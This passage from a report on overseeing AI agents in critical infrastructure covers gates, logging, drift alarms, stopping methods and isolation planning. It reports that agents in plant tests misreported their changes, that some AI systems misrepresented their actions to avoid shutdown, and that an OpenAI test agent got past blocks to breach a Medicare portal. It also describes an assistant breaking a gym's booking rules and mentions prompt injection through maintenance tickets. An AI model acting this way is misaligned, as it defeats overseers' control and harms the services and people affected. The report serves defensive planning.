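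At one operating point, after a 20% increase in the flow into the column, 6 of 10 runs without the gate went badly wrong as the agent kept accepting the plant's worsening condition as its new target. With the gate, the 95th-percentile error fell from 11.5 to 0.77. But the gate passed the early steps because each one looked safe for the next 30 minutes, and by the time it intervened, the last accepted target had drifted. In one case it blocked the agent's attempt to return to the correct target because the sudden change would have broken another limit.

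A one-line correction to the agent's instructions stopped the drift in all ten runs of a follow-up test. The gate had limited the damage, but only correcting the agent kept the column producing what it should. This qualifies the principle that safety should not depend on the agent.

Rosenthal also found that badly placed limits can make a plant unusable. The normal purity target was exactly on one of the nine limits, so a tiny overshoot counted as a violation. These violations accounted for 534 of the gate's 590 interventions. At one otherwise well-behaved operating point, all 50 runs ended at the first step. The equivalent mistake at the reservoir would be to tell the agent to hold the water at 4.85 m, the level at which the monitor takes over.

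The study is a single-author preprint based on one simulated column, and its main results come from one language model. Its gate also made predictions with the same simulator that stood in for the plant. No real operator would have this advantage, because models of a real plant are only approximate.

Faults that several layers share can make protection much weaker than it looks. Suppose the monitor and the float switch each fail once in every 100 times they are needed. If the failures are independent, they fail together once in 10,000 times. But if one in ten monitor failures has a cause that also disables the switch, such as damage to shared wiring, they fail together about once in 900 times.

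The same problem can affect many sites at once. If each of the utility's 200 stations has a 1% chance of an independent monitor fault, about two will have one, but if an engineer copies a wrong takeover level to every station, all 200 monitors will act too late. The utility could reduce this risk by making changes at five stations first and by using a different type of sensor for the safety system.

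Some goals are difficult to express as limits. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that safety checks for vehicles focus on local dangers such as collisions rather than on whether a command still lets the vehicle complete its trip. A pump schedule could similarly keep every tank within its limits at midnight but leave too little water for the morning. A utility can turn part of this goal into a limit by requiring a minimum total volume in storage by 05:00.

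Limits outside the agent are harder to enforce for office work. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) contrasts physical controllers, which formal limits can protect, with changes to cloud-computing systems, where checks for errors of meaning can give only probabilistic assurance. If an agent sends a crew to the wrong street to repair a leak, the work order may have a valid address, a normal cost and a reasonable deadline. No numerical limit would block it, so the utility would have to depend on someone who knows where the leak is to catch the error.

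## Monitoring, stopping and recovery

When an agent makes a mistake that its limits don't block, staff have to notice it, stop the agent and correct the effects. To do this, they will need good records of what the agent was doing.

### Records for reconstructing an incident

Suppose one of the water utility's tanks overflows at 04:00 after a pump has run at 80% all night on the scheduling agent's commands. Investigators would have at least five explanations to check, each against a different record.

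| Possible cause | Record needed |
|---|---|
| A sensor gave the agent a false tank level | The exact input the model received, and a reading from another sensor |
| The supplier had changed the model | The model version and instructions for that run |
| A maintenance ticket contained a prompt injection | The full text of everything the agent retrieved, with its source |
| The supervisor edited the schedule | The proposed and approved versions, with the approver's name and the time |
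| The pump ignored a command to stop | The tool call, the SCADA command and the result that came back |

Each record of a run should carry the same run number. Without one, investigators have to match records by time, and clocks can disagree. If two clocks are 90 seconds apart and an agent acts every five seconds, an investigator could pair a command with readings from 18 actions earlier. The Australian Signals Directorate's July guide to isolating vital systems (2026) lists time synchronisation among the services that OT often takes from corporate networks or the internet. Clocks may therefore drift apart if an operator isolates OT from those networks in an emergency.

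ASD's ACSC advises operators to log an agent's use of memory, record the results of its tool calls in a form people can read, and require a person to approve any request to delete logs. It also advises them to prioritise reviewing cases where a guardrail or a human reviewer refused an action, since a refusal may be the first sign of trouble.

An agent that acts every five seconds takes 17,280 actions a day. If the log record for each action includes 50 kB of instructions and data, six months of logs come to about 156 GB. If 45 kB of that is identical in every record, the operator can store it once and have each record refer to it, which reduces the total to about 16 GB and makes the logs much easier to search.

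### Why an agent's explanation is not a record

When staff ask a language-model agent why it left a pump on, the model writes a new answer from whatever is in its input at that moment, and this answer may not describe the process behind the earlier command. The agents in Joo and Kim's plant tests reported changes they had never made. ASD's ACSC warns that some AI systems have misrepresented their actions to avoid shutdown, and recommends checking agents' reports against system logs and several independent monitors.

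The text a model writes before it acts is still worth keeping, because it may mention the ticket or reading that misled the model. Investigators should treat this text as a lead and check it against other records.

They can also test the suspicious ticket's effect by running the saved inputs repeatedly, say 20 times with the ticket and 20 times without it. One rerun proves little because the model's output varies. If 14 of the first 20 schedules overfill the tank and none of the second 20 do, the ticket very probably contributed. The test works only if the utility saved the complete inputs and can still run the old model version.

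### Detecting drift and unusual behaviour

The simplest way to detect drift is to compare an agent's forecasts with what happened. Suppose the scheduler predicts each tank's level at 05:00, and its errors normally average zero, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. After a new housing estate opens, one tank's level averages 2 points below the forecast.

An alarm that sounds when a single night's shortfall exceeds 6 points would take about 44 nights on average to detect this. A running total is much quicker:

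tonight's total = last night's total + tonight's shortfall − 1

The total resets to zero whenever it would go negative, and the alarm sounds when it passes 8. A steady shortfall of 2 points adds about 1 point a night, so the alarm sounds after about eight nights. It would also give a false alarm about once a year, compared with once every two years for the single-night alarm. (These figures assume that each night's error is independent and follows a normal distribution.)

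Operators can monitor behaviour in a similar way, by recording which tools an agent normally uses, how often and at what hours. ASD's ACSC suggests comparing an agent's current objective with the approved one before it acts, and automatically restricting its permissions when it acts unexpectedly. False alarms are a bigger problem here. A detector that wrongly flags one action in a thousand would raise about 17 alarms a day for the agent that acts every five seconds.

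The agencies also caution that detectors tuned to normal behaviour can miss an intruder who uses a trusted agent's identity. A detector that keeps updating its baseline of normal behaviour could similarly miss gradual changes in an agent's behaviour. The utility should also compare new behaviour with a fixed baseline from when it approved the agent.

### How much happens before containment

Thapa and colleagues argue that AI-security research concentrates on the accuracy or speed of detectors, while operators need to know how long an incident continues. They call this duration detection-to-containment latency, although it runs from the start of the unsafe behaviour rather than from its detection. It ends when staff have contained the problem, switched to a safe fallback or handed control to someone else.

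Suppose the utility adds a second agent, which adjusts pump speeds every five seconds. The times below are invented, except the hour for the decision, which comes from Florian Roth, a researcher at the security company Nextron Systems. He said in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* that an alert can arrive in seconds but a decision to take a live system offline can still take an hour. He was talking about attacks by other people's agents, but the delay would matter just as much if the agent were the operator's own.

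| Stage | Minutes | Actions by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the unsafe behaviour | 2 | 24 |
| Check that the alert is real | 10 | 120 |
| Work out what is happening | 15 | 180 |
| Decide whether to stop the agent | 60 | 720 |
| Stop it | 3 | 36 |
| **Total** | **90** | **1,080** |

Staff then have to confirm that the agent has stopped. If the stop failed and they need ten minutes to find out, the agent takes another 120 actions.

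A faster detector would barely help, since detection takes only 2 of the 90 minutes. The utility would gain far more by letting the shift supervisor pause the agent before discussing it. If the supervisor paused the agent one minute after the alert, it would take 36 actions instead of 1,080.

Some pauses will be unnecessary, but they may be cheap. If the agent saves $300 of electricity a day, a needless one-hour pause costs $12.50. If a flood would cost $50,000 and a pause would prevent it, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a flood is above 1 in 4,000. This reasoning assumes there is a safe fallback when the agent stops. Stopping an agent that is holding an unstable process steady may be more dangerous than leaving it running for a few minutes, so engineers need to work out in advance whether each agent can be stopped safely.

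Long approval chains seem to be a common problem in defending against AI-driven attacks. Help Net Security reports that a draft briefing from the Cloud Security Alliance lists them among defenders' hardest gaps, along with response teams built to handle one incident at a time. The briefing draws partly on a private meeting with more than 800 security chiefs.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the government agency that owns the site, had not deployed the agent and had no control over it. OpenAI was running the agent in an internal test, without the safeguards it usually applies to its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending.

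According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages released to parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. Then, without an account or password, it got the Medicare portal's server to run instructions sent through the public reporting page. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the agent had met blocks and found a way around them.

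| Stage | Period (Australian Eastern Standard Time) | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Breach until OpenAI documented it | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| Documentation until OpenAI's email | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| Email until Services Australia saw it | 10 September, 02:42, to 11 September, 14:12 | 35.5 hours |
| Seeing the email until the portal went offline | 11 September, 14:12, to 15 September, 18:00 | Just over 4 days |

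The sequence took 88 days, and OpenAI sent its email on day 83. The agent had apparently finished long before then, but the flaw it had used was still there and others could have found it.

OpenAI discovered the breach while searching through billions of evaluation and training runs. It evidently had logs of what the agent had done, but logs do little to speed up an operator's response if nobody looks at them until weeks later. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts". Checking the facts is reasonable, but OpenAI could have sent a short warning on the first day and the details later.

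Services Australia's own delay began when OpenAI wrote to a mailbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. The agency had a security centre that worked around the clock, so an urgent route to it might have saved most of the 35 hours. Other operators could publish a contact that staff monitor day and night, and ask their AI suppliers to use it.

Services Australia could not have paused the agent or withdrawn its permissions. It could only secure the portal and watch for attacks, for example by setting an alarm for a visitor who succeeds after a series of refusals. In September, its cyber security team reviewed its logs to check OpenAI's account of what happened. By 18 September the team was looking for events 91 days old, so an operator that deletes its logs after 60 days would have had to rely on OpenAI's account.

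The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach on 19 September, nine days after the email. The agency had rated the impact as low and sensibly concentrated first on confirming the flaw and closing the portal. Still, telling the institute sooner would have taken little effort, and its staff might have helped to interpret what the agent had done.

### CSIRO's five assurance criteria

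In their August 2026 review, Thapa and colleagues at CSIRO propose five criteria for judging whether a security technique is likely to remain useful in critical infrastructure. The first is time to containment. The questions in the table apply these criteria to the water utility.

| Criterion | What operators need | Question for the utility |
|---|---|---|
| Detection-to-containment latency | Fast containment, with few false alarms and a clear response | How long after the first bad command are the pumps back on their fixed rules? |
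| Explainability and interpretability | Information that helps staff decide whether to trust, override or escalate | Does the display show the agent's uncertainty, any limit it has broken and the available fallback? |
| Adversarial robustness | Acceptable safety when attacks and operating problems occur together | What happens if a malicious ticket arrives during a burst main? |
| Supply-chain risk mitigation | Checks on where components came from, control over updates, and quick rollback | Can staff restore last month's model tonight? |
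| Incident response | Plans that cover models, prompts, data sources, tool permissions and authority to decide | Who saves the agent's memory before somebody resets it? |

Thapa and colleagues derived the criteria by comparing researchers' usual assumptions with the constraints that the literature says operators work under. They did not test the criteria with operators or set pass marks, and they say the list is not a complete compliance framework. The list is most useful for finding gaps. For example, a supplier's proof of where a model came from would count towards the fourth criterion but would not show that the model behaves safely.

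The criteria can also conflict. Deleting a faulty agent and starting a clean copy may be the quickest way to contain it, but could destroy the memory that investigators need. Software that automatically saves a snapshot before any reset would avoid this conflict.

### What each way of stopping leaves unfinished

The table applies four ways of stopping an agent to the water utility. The effects are inferences from how its equipment works.

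| Method | What it stops | What it can leave unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | New decisions | Pumps keep their last speed, and queued commands may still run |
| Withdrawal of credentials | New authorised commands | Existing tokens may still work, and the agent keeps running |
| Disconnection | All traffic between the agent and the equipment | Pumps keep their last speed, and staff may lose readings that used the same link |
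| Return to manual control | The agent's authority over the pumps | Staff take over operations that are half complete |

**A pause** stops the agent but leaves the pump running. Suppose a reservoir is at 4.5 m and rising by 1 cm a minute, and the agent plans to stop the pump at 02:30. Staff pause the agent at 02:10 because of a fault elsewhere. Nobody stops the pump at 02:30, so the water reaches 4.85 m at 02:45, when the safety monitor takes over. The monitor prevents a flood, but it should not have been needed. A better design gives every command an expiry time, so that the pump returns to its fixed rules at 02:30 unless the agent renews the command.

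**Withdrawing credentials** is more useful when staff suspect that someone has stolen the agent's identity. If the equipment accepts five-minute tokens without checking whether they have been withdrawn, an agent that acts every five seconds could take up to 60 more actions. It might also look for other credentials, so staff should stop the program as well.

The surest way to cut off an agent that may be hostile is to disconnect it. The station controllers then need a rule for what to do next, such as returning to their fixed programs after ten minutes without a valid command. That rule would also protect the stations during an ordinary network fault.

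**Manual control** depends on how many people are available. Staff can run all 200 stations from the SCADA screens if those still work. If crews have to visit each station instead, five crews taking 30 minutes per station, including travel, will need 20 hours to bring them all under manual control. The utility should decide beforehand which stations to visit first. The crews also need to know what the agent had started. If it had opened a valve to flush a pipe, for example, somebody has to close it.

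ASD's ACSC recommends that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to people by default, but also that they keep some functions when others fail. The pump scheduler could do both if it kept forecasting tank levels after losing the ability to send schedules. Staff would have to treat its forecasts with care until they knew what had gone wrong.

### Rollback and actions that nobody can undo

ASD's ACSC advises operators to keep earlier versions of an agent so they can return to one known to work. Restoring only the model may not be enough. If a malicious ticket caused the agent to save a false note in its memory, the earlier model will read the same note. Staff need to restore the model, instructions, memory and tool settings to their state before the fault, and check that the tank data are correct.

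Restoring the agent does not undo the 720 changes it made to the pumps. Reversing them one at a time would be slow and could be dangerous, because demand has changed and staff may have made their own corrections. It is usually better to choose settings that suit the current tank levels and move to them gradually.

Some effects of an agent's actions, such as a flooded street, cannot be undone, and others can be undone only with someone else's help. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an AI assistant that changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not put them back. An infrastructure agent could similarly cancel a contractor's visit and be unable to restore it because the contractor had given the time to another client.

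Holding such a cancellation for 30 minutes, much as Railway now holds deletions for 48 hours, would give staff time to notice it, but only if somebody reviews the queue.

### Running in isolation for weeks

An operator may also have to switch off an agent that is working properly. In May 2026 CISA launched CI Fortify, an initiative to help infrastructure operators keep running during a major cyber attack or a conflict. It follows advice that Australia published in 2025. Cybersecurity Dive quotes CISA as telling operators to assume that telecommunications, internet links and suppliers will be unreliable, and that attackers will already have some access to the OT network.

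The initiative has two planning goals. The first is isolation, which means cutting vital systems off from other networks while continuing to provide essential services "for weeks to months". The second is recovery, which includes keeping backups and practising switching to manual operation in case isolation fails.

The Australian Signals Directorate's July guide, which CISA also published, advises operators to prepare by identifying the systems their service depends on, mapping every connection to them, including cloud services, and building points where they can cut those connections. Operators should then plan the cuts in stages and decide in advance what will trigger each stage. In the guide's example, a fictional electricity company first blocks remote workers, then on-site remote access, then all links between OT and other networks. After that it cuts lower-priority links to other OT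 networks, and finally isolates its vital systems completely.

The guide does not mention AI, but following it would affect an agent that runs in the cloud. The water utility's scheduler would stop working at the third stage, when it could no longer receive tank levels or return a schedule. If the utility kept exporting data through a one-way link, as the guide allows in some cases, the agent could still give advice by another route, such as a phone call from the business office, but only while the internet worked. The utility should plan for months without the agent.

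That makes the stations' fixed rules and the supervisors' manual skills part of the emergency plan, and is a good reason to keep the agent out of any task the utility could not do without it. Water companies have fewer options than some other operators when capacity falls. Acting CISA director Nick Andersen told reporters that energy utilities can then choose to supply one customer over another, but that water systems are not designed to work that way.

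Running the agent on the utility's own computers would remove the cloud connection but might leave other dependencies. The software might still need to contact a licence server, check a password on the business network or fetch electricity prices. Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* says operators should look for recovery procedures with such dependencies. A small learned controller that needs only local sensors would be easier to isolate than a large language model. Both would miss security updates while isolated, a risk listed in the July guide.

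Isolation, like everyday network separation, does little against an attacker who is already inside, as Duncan Greatwood, head of the security company Xage, told Infosecurity Magazine for its article *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*.

The utility should also plan how to reconnect the cloud agent. After eight weeks, the agent's memory of the network would be out of date, and the supplier might have replaced its model. The utility should run another parallel trial before giving the agent control again.

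### Drills and withdrawn agents

Operators have reported very little about how quickly they can stop an agent. The accounts of Google's cooling system and the distillation column in Japan describe how staff can take back control, but give no timings from drills. One Australian operator told CSIRO that it had switched off agent functions in its software, but this was a decision not to use them rather than a test of stopping them.

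Crowell & Moring report that CISA wants operators to practise manual operation in exercises as well as plan for it. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends periodically testing the isolation of all vital systems together, because testing only some may miss a shared dependency. *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance*, from the water sector's security information body, WaterISAC, repeats the isolation guide's advice to keep a printed copy of the plan offline.

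A stop test for an agent could follow the same approach. On a quiet night, the utility could simulate a fault without telling the shift supervisor, and time how long it takes someone to confirm that the pumps are back on their fixed rules. Suppose four tests take 6, 9, 7 and 41 minutes, and the last was slow because the supervisor rang a manager for permission. The average is about 16 minutes, but the utility should plan for at least 41. An agent acting every five seconds would take 492 actions in that time. The utility should also tell its supervisors that they do not need permission to stop the agent.

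Permanently withdrawing an agent takes longer than stopping it. Australian government guidance calls for agencies to securely decommission an agent's data, memory, tools and logs as well as the agent itself, according to Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI*. An operator should first revoke the agent's credentials and check that no other program still relies on its output. It should dispose of the logs last, once nobody could need them for an investigation.
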